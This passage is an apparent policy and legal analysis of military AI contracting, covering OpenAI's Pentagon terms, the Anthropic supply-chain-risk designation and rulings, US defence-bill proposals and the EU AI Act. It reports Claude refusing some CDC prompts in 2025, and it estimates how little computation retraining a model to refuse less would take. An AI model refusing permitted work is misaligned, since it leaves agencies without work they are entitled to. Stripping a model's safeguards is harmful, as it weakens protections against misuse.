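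The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in the field, but the deputy secretary can waive these requirements when there is an urgent military need. Under last year's defence bill, the Pentagon has to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver. In a June memorandum, the president also told the Pentagon to update the whole directive within 90 days, by early September, so what counts as lawful under a contract could change without a vote in Congress.

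OpenAI says its contract protects it against later changes to laws and policies because it refers to them "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. The sentence that requires testing of AI in autonomous systems gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. A court might apply the date to both sentences, but the department could argue that the undated one refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

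### What "lawful" leaves open on surveillance

Surveillance is a difficult case because the government may be able to learn a great deal about Americans legally. Companies collect location records from phone apps and sell them, and US agencies have argued that they can buy such data without a warrant. An agency could buy the records of a million phones in an American city and use a model to list everyone who attended a protest and where each of them sleeps. The agency's lawyers might not consider this mass surveillance, though most people would.

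AI makes the gap more important. Ten years ago, an agency that bought the same records would have needed many analysts to study so many people individually. A model can do this cheaply, so a rule that seemed tolerable when agencies had too few analysts may now permit something legislators never considered.

OpenAI's original wording would probably not have covered the protest example. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with the Fourth Amendment and several other authorities. An agency could have argued that its monitoring was constrained, or that data anyone could buy was not private.

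On 2 March, two days after publishing its statement, OpenAI added stronger language saying that the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The parties recorded their understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. The addition covers the protest example fairly directly and shows that the word "lawful" alone had not settled that case.

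Some gaps remain. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow an agency to learn about Americans incidentally while studying a foreign data set. The legal term "US persons" mainly covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago may fall outside it. Because the new limit starts with "consistent with applicable laws", the department might also argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. That reading would make the explicit mention of commercially bought data almost pointless, so OpenAI probably has the stronger argument.

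The published extracts do not name an arbitrator for disputes or give OpenAI a vote on the department's legal interpretations. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The June memorandum is also intended to stop vendors from cutting off systems that forces rely on. Courts could interpret the contract, but much of the evidence would be classified.

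### The arguments over who decides

The government's case rests on accountability. The White House memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can investigate the military or withhold money, but neither has such power over the chief executive of an AI company, who may have commercial reasons for a policy and can change it overnight. Officials see no reason to treat a software company differently from a missile maker, which does not approve each target.

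They also argue that a unit planning an operation around a model needs to know that the vendor will not switch it off halfway through. The June memorandum pairs this concern with a policy of buying from several vendors, so that the military doesn't depend on any one of them.

This argument is strong against letting a vendor veto individual operations but weaker against limits that both sides agree on in advance. If a contract excludes fully autonomous weapons, the military knows before the mission that it needs another tool for that job. Government buyers routinely accept limits on what they purchase, and the department can choose another supplier.

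Critics reply that the chain of command is only as good as the rules it enforces, and that the rules on military AI are limited. The department writes some of them, can waive others, and is now trying to move faster. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to add safeguards that protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Developers may also know better than their customers where a model is unreliable. A company might exclude autonomous weapons for technical as well as ethical reasons, for example because its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers.

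A weakness in the critics' argument is that a vendor's refusal protects the public only while its competitors refuse too. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon turned to companies with different terms. Because the contracts are private, the public also has to rely on leaks, lawsuits and selective extracts to learn what the limits are. Both problems are reasons to put the limits in a statute, which would bind the military whichever model it used.

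### The defence bill

Congress can do that through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December. Negotiators worked from the version the committee reported in June and the one the House passed in July. Both versions addressed autonomous weapons by changing the rules that determine what counts as "lawful", not by banning any-lawful-use clauses.

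The Senate committee's draft was the stricter one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would have written the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specified what the standard required. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also have banned the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and created a database of failures and near misses. It largely followed a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

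The House draft left more of the details to the Pentagon. It gave the department a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. A separate section in the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text provided for a framework to deploy AI models rapidly.

If the Senate's approach becomes law, contracts like OpenAI's will change in effect without being amended. Uses that violate the new requirements will no longer be lawful, and the Pentagon will not be able to permit them again by rewriting a directive. The House's approach would leave the Pentagon most of its discretion. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver process, which may leave a loophole.

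The Senate committee's proposed protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. Limits on the purchase of commercial location data could therefore still depend on each contract, with OpenAI's customers subject to a limit that users of another company's model might not have.

Other proposals focus on oversight. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve high-consequence uses in writing after testing and legal review, and would normally give Congress 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category of use. These uses would include support for lethal targeting and some analysis of people inside the United States. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026),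 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Such reports could show Congress how the military was using a model under an any-lawful-use clause. The public cannot currently see this use, and in some cases neither can the developer.

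## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic and the court rulings

Until February 2026, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The military had a government version, Claude Gov. The usage policy for this work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court's ruling in one of the two cases that followed.

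### From ultimatum to designation

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law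 lets the government require companies to put defence orders first.

The two threats are hard to reconcile because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the other implies that it is essential to the military.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity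 with Anthropic".

The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI service that day, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March to justify the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The company received its designation letter the same day. The government had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

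### What the government forbade, and to whom

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March under different statutes, so there were four measures in all.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids | After the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology | California court ruled against it |
| Hegseth's post | Companies that do business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | California court ruled against it |
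| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in purchases for national-security systems | California court set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work | Appeals court upheld it |

Hegseth's post set out by far the broadest restriction on private companies. Read literally, it would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a restriction, but Hegseth never withdrew the post.

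Government lawyers also narrowed the section 3252 designation in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they gave assurances that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said contractors could use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

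The surviving designation is harder to work around because it blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reports. An aircraft maker can still use Claude to design an airliner but not to fulfil an Air Force order. Many companies would struggle to separate the two kinds of work. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by attorneys at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%.

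### Two statutes and two courts

Both statutes let the government exclude a technology supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The head of the Pentagon | The head of an agency |
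| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice | Explanation to committees in Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can come afterwards if the need is urgent |
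| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the two statutes have different rules on judicial review (last row). Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713. It made no such rule for section 3252, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in California, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

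On 26 March the California judge temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the panel as saying that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have involved judges in how the military obtains AI during a war.

### The California ruling on retaliation

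On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law firm Jones Walker identifies three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It had in effect barred the company permanently without the prior notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The designation had also exceeded Hegseth's authority under section 3252.

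To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Its best argument on motive was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the company suffered no penalty until it rejected the contract term. Judge Lin replied that the restrictions were two years old and that the Pentagon had not seen them as a security risk. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent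 with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential, Michael had kept negotiating after calling it hostile, and officials later discussed how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cyber defence.

Much of the case concerned what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. Claude Gov has monitoring software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene. The government eventually dropped its claim about mid-operation shutdowns and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Judge Lin answered that many vendors could hide something in an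 update, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to deploy it.

She read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, so it did not fit a company that had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It asserted that no milder measure was available but never discussed any. Its own regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

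The government won on one constitutional claim because Anthropic had not shown clearly enough that Trump had exceeded his powers. The Pentagon can still choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court on a vendor's power over its model

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

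The majority started from the broader wording of the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The judges read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even without a bad motive. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

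According to the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains its models to decline certain tasks. The company "encodes restrictions into Claude", the majority wrote, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. The California record contains one example from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that anyone there thought the refusals were malicious.

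The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record connect the dispute to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

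In Washington too, Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon does depend on Anthropic in this way. It can reject a new version that fails its tests, but then it has to keep the old one while its rivals' systems improve. Tests may also miss a refusal that Claude makes only in unusual situations. But every developer that trains its own models has this power, so this power does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

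The majority's evidence also did not fully match the dispute. The parties had argued over two written limits on use, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on military systems. The majority relied partly on refusals trained into the model, which an any-lawful-use clause would not have removed.

The judges had little difficulty with the remaining objections:

- **Milder measures.** Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor.
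- **Notice.** Any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the Pentagon sent it the supporting documents on 19 March, considered its response and rejected it on 3 June.
- **Speech.** The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term, and its support for AI regulation was not the reason.

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, yet Judge Lin found that he was punishing criticism, while the majority found that he was responding to a refusal. The courts may have differed partly because they considered different speech. The majority's summary refers to Anthropic's support for regulation, which the government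 had tolerated for years, while Judge Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand.

### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought "manipulate" had to take its meaning from the words around it. Listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it suggested deliberate subversion and deceit. She did not believe Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

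The majority has a reasonable textual answer, since Congress already had a law about adversaries who "subvert" systems and chose broader words in 2018. But the broader reading has almost no limit. Any company that designs a product influences what it will and won't do, so a spreadsheet program that blocks macros from unknown senders could be said to "deny" a function. Under Henderson's reading, the government could still exclude saboteurs and stop buying from vendors it finds difficult. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

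The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defends the government's position, arguing that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true, but the government could deal with much of the risk by deciding not to buy from the vendor. The government's reason for going further was that Claude might still reach military systems through subcontractors. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to address it.

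On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force.

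### What a developer can still refuse

Suppose a developer sells a model to an Army medical laboratory, and a filter blocks the laboratory's questions about nerve agents. The Army asks the developer to remove the filter. The developer declines and does not tell the press.

The Army can buy another model, and Anthropic never disputed this. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can probably also exclude the developer from all its contracts and subcontracts. The filter prevents the laboratory from using a function, and the developer's good reasons for having the filter are irrelevant. Hegseth would need to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority did not require him to examine the alternatives closely. The California ruling on speech would not help this developer, because the developer has not said anything in public.

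The same reading could cover developers that have accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's right to update its filters on classified networks arguably gives it more power over a working system than Anthropic had. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Section 4713 is available to agency heads generally, so an agency might also use it against a civilian vendor whose refusals comply with the GSA's standard clause.

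The government may not punish a developer for going to the newspapers. Both courts treated advocacy about AI safety as protected speech. However, the protection depends on proving motive. A future memorandum that, unlike Michael's, cited only the rejected contract term and left out the press would be much harder to challenge, even if the criticism had angered the official who signed it. The developer's other customers are better protected, because the government has conceded that section 3252 does not authorize a ban on all business with a company.

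Neither court ruled on whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to override a developer's safeguards, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to invoke it. That threat was more serious for the safeguards than the supply-chain-risk designation. A designated developer loses customers but can keep its model as it is, while a successful order under the Act would take that choice away. The government might fairly easily justify an order to supply an existing model without two contract terms. A court might well be more skeptical of an order to retrain the model to refuse less, because engineers would have to make a product the company had never sold.

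Anthropic's two limits were its own policy, and it could have dropped them without breaking any statute. The courts therefore also did not have to consider a safeguard that another law requires.

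## Whether one model can meet both sets of rules

Anthropic was defending limits that no law required. But EU law requires a developer that also sells its model in Europe to mitigate systemic risk, while some US buyers want fewer refusals.

Two rules conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. This would happen if an EU law required every copy of a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and a US law required every copy to answer them. Neither law exists, and most differences between US and EU requirements are in how strict they are. For example, a developer that reports every serious cybersecurity breach within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and the Code of Practice's five-day deadline. If two customers want opposite things, the developer can often supply two versions of the model.

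A developer can agree in a contract with a US agency to do something that EU law forbids, but signing is voluntary, and a European court is unlikely to accept the contract as an excuse for breaking EU law.

Following the stricter rule everywhere also carries some risk in the United States. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could be an unfair or deceptive practice. His letter was about online platforms and did not create a new legal duty. A developer can reduce the risk by explaining its safeguards openly and adopting them for its own reasons. This is easy for a bioweapons filter but harder for a safeguard that only EU regulators want.

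### Where the AI Act applies

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Examples in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on scope include offering the model through an app, a cloud service or a download, and copying it onto a customer's own computers. A US company that supplies a model to customers in France is therefore covered even if all its servers are in the United States.

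A developer can also stay out of the EU. Under the guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the model's provider. The effect of a partial exclusion is less certain. Meta's usage policy for Llama 4 withholds rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU, but not from end users of products that contain it. Meta would have trouble arguing that this policy keeps the model off the EU market altogether.

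The territorial limit helps a developer less when the government model is a version of one it also sells in Europe. A model's lifecycle includes every later version its provider makes, so a copy retrained for the US Army may be a version of a model already subject to the Act.

That doesn't mean the Army's copy has to refuse what the public one refuses. Article 55 is about systemic risks "at Union level". A version that only Americans can use, on American networks, matters under that article only if it creates a risk in the EU, for instance because someone could steal it.

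### The military exclusion and its gap

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies, but it mentions only systems. The Act's two research exclusions mention both systems and models, which suggests that the drafters left models out of Article 2(3) deliberately.

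Read literally, the Act would exclude a targeting system built for the French army but could still cover the general-purpose model inside it. One argument against this reading is that regulating a model that exists only inside excluded systems would indirectly regulate those systems. Another is that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security. This second argument would help the French army more than the Pentagon, because it concerns the powers of EU countries. No court has settled whether the Act covers such models.

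The doubt has limited practical importance. If the provider also sells the model to the public in the EU, the Act covers the model regardless of how the army uses it. If the model was made for an army and never sold to anyone else, the Commission probably won't enforce the Act, because that would mean a conflict with a member state's defence ministry over a disputed reading based on a missing word.

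The word "exclusively" has more practical effect. According to Recital 24, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that someone later uses for policing or disaster relief, and whoever uses it that way should make it comply.

The recital covers military systems that move into civilian life, so the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026) goes too far when it argues that the exemption leaves no mechanism for them. But the recital is of limited use if nobody is watching for the move. The foundation's proposal to track systems through their whole lifecycle, including any transition to civilian use, would help detect it.

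### When a modified model counts as new

Under the Commission's guidelines, the effect of retraining a model depends mostly on who does it.

| Who modifies the model | Computation used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider, or someone acting for it | Any amount | Still the same model; the provider's duties continue |
| Another company | Up to a third of the original training computation | The company normally does not become the model's provider |
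| Another company | More than a third | The company becomes a provider; if the original model had systemic risk, it takes on the duties for systemic risk as well |

A company that doesn't know how much computation the original training took can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The test works badly for refusals, because a company could remove most of a model's trained safeguards with far less computation than the threshold. In the earlier example, a model with 500 billion parameters took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so another company would become its provider only if it used more than 10^25 operations to modify it. By the same rule of thumb, retraining the model to refuse less, using 100,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20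 operations, or about 1/33,000 of the threshold.

The Commission uses computation as a proxy for whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could argue that a small modification with drastic effects also counts, though a company that had relied on the published figure could reasonably object.

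### What developers publish about their versions

Developers disclose fairly little about how government versions of their models behave. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that they refuse less when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. OpenAI's January 2025 announcement of ChatGPT Gov mainly covered security and how agencies could run the product in their own cloud accounts. Neither announcement compared refusal rates for the public and government versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the versions differ in this respect. OpenAI's figures for Daybreak are more informative, but they describe a programme for security professionals.

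Regional settings mostly concern data. OpenAI, for example, lets business customers store their data in Europe, which does not in itself change what the model refuses. Safeguards can also vary by place, so a company can apply a country's rule without applying it worldwide. In January 2026, X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing in countries where such images are illegal. A regional filter is weaker than one that covers everyone, because a determined user can disguise their location.

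### The US demand to disclose configuration for foreign rules

The General Services Administration's March draft required contractors to disclose such settings. Within 30 days of winning a contract, a contractor had to list every AI system it used in performing the contract and say whether anyone had adapted each one to a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial" framework of rules.

The earlier draft was badly worded. A vendor could have read it as covering California's SB 53, since California is not the US federal government. "Commercial" frameworks might also have included the voluntary standards that many companies follow. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that the June draft kept the duty and the 30-day deadline but changed the wording to non-US "statutes, regulations, or policies", which removes most of the confusion.

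The March draft required 30 days' written notice of any planned material change to what the vendor had disclosed. The June draft required the same notice before a vendor modified a model to meet a non-US government requirement, according to Parker Poe (2026).

GSA's March draft would have let an agency and a vendor renegotiate some paragraphs for a particular order, including those containing the ban on refusals and the 30-day notice, but not the initial disclosure. A vendor that negotiated away the ban on refusals would still have had to disclose whether its model was configured to meet EU rules.

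Requiring a vendor to disclose its safeguards does not prohibit them, so a vendor could disclose that it had designed its filters with the AI Act in mind and keep them. Deciding what to disclose is harder, because a company may have a bioweapons filter because of its own policy, its framework under California law and the EU's Code, all at the same time. A careful vendor would probably disclose all of its safeguards against systemic risk, which would tell the agency very little. The agency could still use the answer as a reason to test the model more closely or to choose a competitor.

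It is less certain that the duty survives in the final text. Will does not list its removal among the changes, and according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, parts of the final clause still impose requirements on the origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control of models. This suggests GSA is still interested in foreign influence, but a rule about who controls a model differs from one about which laws shaped its filters. GSA has said it does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The duty has probably survived in some form, and a vendor should check the exact wording in its own contract before changing a model for the EU.

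### A lower-refusal version on a classified US network

Suppose a developer retrains its public model to answer military doctors' questions about nerve agents, and installs the new version on a classified network in Virginia. The developer still sells the public model in Europe.

In the US, the Pentagon requires "all lawful use" without contractual exceptions, as Goutbeek noted in *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (2026). The developer also needs the government's approval for material changes. California's law still applies to the developer's published framework, except where the law strictly conflicts with the federal contract.

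The EU's AI Act doesn't require this version to refuse anything, because the developer hasn't offered it to anyone in Europe. The result is probably the same if American forces use it at a base in Germany, because the system would be used inside the EU but exclusively for military purposes. The only remaining doubt would be about the underlying model.

The two sets of rules therefore do not conflict over refusals, but they could conflict over updates if the public and military versions ran on one shared copy. The EU might expect the developer to strengthen the safeguards quickly, before the Pentagon had approved any change. Separate copies solve this because the developer can update the public model without changing the military one. The developer then has to test and maintain two models that differ more with each update.

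Secrecy is the more serious problem. If the classified version counts as part of the model that a signatory has to assess, a complete Model Report would describe it. But the Code's exception for national-security law lets the signatory leave out what the US government has classified.

But Article 91, under which the Commission requests information, has no exception for foreign secrecy law. If the Commission asked how the developer protects the classified version against theft, and US law made it a crime to answer, the developer could not obey both laws. The conflict would be about information, not about the safeguard itself. The Commission has little reason to force such a conflict. It could instead ask for a general assurance, or for evidence about the public model's security where the two versions share the same protections.

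### A US civilian agency on the public service

A food-safety agency that buys ordinary subscriptions uses the same model as a bakery in Ohio or a university in Ghent. Article 55 applies to the developer because it sells the model in Europe. The state laws apply to the developer's framework, and GSA's clause applies to the agency's use of the service.

The March draft, the most demanding of the US drafts, would have prevented the agency from buying what everyone else buys. The vendor would have had to switch off the filters that reflected its own policy in the agency's version, while leaving them on for customers in Ghent. That is technically possible because developers can apply filters account by account. EU law would not have prevented it, though the developer would have had to count the unfiltered accounts in its risk assessment. The vendor would therefore have needed two configurations,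 but the US and EU rules would not have conflicted.

GSA has since moved towards that arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft limits the licence to the scope of the contract and the model's commercially available features. PilieroMazza says a vendor could keep government data separate without running a dedicated copy of the service for the agency. The ban on refusals is also gone, so the developer can keep its EU-grade safeguards on for the agency.

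One possible conflict is over timing. Suppose the AI Office finds the model's biology filter too weak, and the Commission orders a better one within ten days. If the agency's contract contains the June draft's rule, the vendor has to give 30 days' notice before modifying the model to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor running a single worldwide service could not meet both deadlines.

The vendor could switch on the new filter for European users first and for the agency 20 days later. It could also ask the contracting officer to accept shorter notice, which the officer might readily do for a bioweapons filter. If the fix required retraining, the vendor could leave the agency on the old model for the rest of the month. The rules conflict only for a vendor that cannot run different versions for different customers, and a company of any size ought to be able to do that.

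### A European ministry buying a US model

A health ministry in an EU country is an ordinary European customer when it buys a US model. The developer has placed the model on the EU market, so the developer must meet Article 55 if the model has systemic risk. The ministry has its own duties if it uses the model for sensitive decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications and deciding on access to essential public services among the high-risk uses, though the EU has postponed most of the rules for these.

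US law adds little. GSA's clause covers only purchases by American agencies, and the Pentagon's terms cover only its own contracts. California's law, however, applies to the developer whoever the customer is. The state laws' exclusion for lawful federal activity doesn't extend to foreign governments, so the developer may have to consider in its plan what a European buyer could do with the model.

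The ministry itself might want a version that refuses fewer requests, for instance for a laboratory that prepares for chemical attacks. Neither US nor EU rules prevent the developer from providing one. The Code permits access for vetted users, as long as the developer includes that version in its assessment and still finds the risk acceptable.

A defence ministry has more freedom. If the developer builds a version exclusively for the ministry, the Act does not cover that system and may not cover the version of the model inside it. The model's refusals would then depend on the contract and national law, much as they do in the United States. The ministry would negotiate with a foreign company whose government can be a more important customer. The Heinrich Böll Foundation worries about this dependence, and notes that the Trump administration is promoting exports of American AI packages to its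 allies partly so that they adopt American approaches to governing AI.

The purchase also doesn't protect Europeans from how the US government uses its own copy. The Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that US law authorises AI-enabled surveillance of non-Americans abroad, and that the limits Anthropic fought for would not have prevented it because they concerned Americans. That may be a good reason for a ministry to hesitate, but it doesn't create a legal conflict, because the ministry can buy a fully compliant model from a company that sells a very different one to American intelligence agencies.

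### A government version that reaches the commercial product

Suppose, as a last case, that a developer retrains a model for Army explosives engineers and finds that the new version also writes better code. By mistake or as a shortcut, the developer therefore uses its weights as the starting point for the next public model and trains the refusals back in.

Once the developer offers the public model in Europe, the military exclusion does not apply, and the model needs a full assessment before release. The developer could hardly use the Code's lighter process for models that are as safe as an earlier one, because it knows that the new model's safeguards have a different history from the earlier model's. It would have to show that the restored refusals withstand attempts to remove them. In California, it would also need to publish a transparency report for the new model.

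The US customer may forbid this. GSA's March draft would have barred a vendor from deriving any benefit elsewhere from a custom government model without written permission. The Pentagon's equivalent terms are mostly secret, but they are probably no looser for a model trained for explosives work. Both US and EU rules therefore give the developer a reason to keep the two versions separate, since a single release that ignored them could breach both a US contract and EU law.

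Looser settings can reach the wrong users more easily than separate model weights can. For example, a routing error might give public users the government's looser filters for a weekend. If nobody comes to harm, this is not a serious incident under the Code, but the developer would have to fix it at once and update its Model Report if the error undermined the case for release. California could seek a penalty if the developer promised in its published framework that the filters are always on. The developer might also have to notify any civilian agency on the same service, within seven days, that the guardrails had weakened. It can take all these steps without breaking any of the rules, provided that nothing in the report to Brussels is classified.

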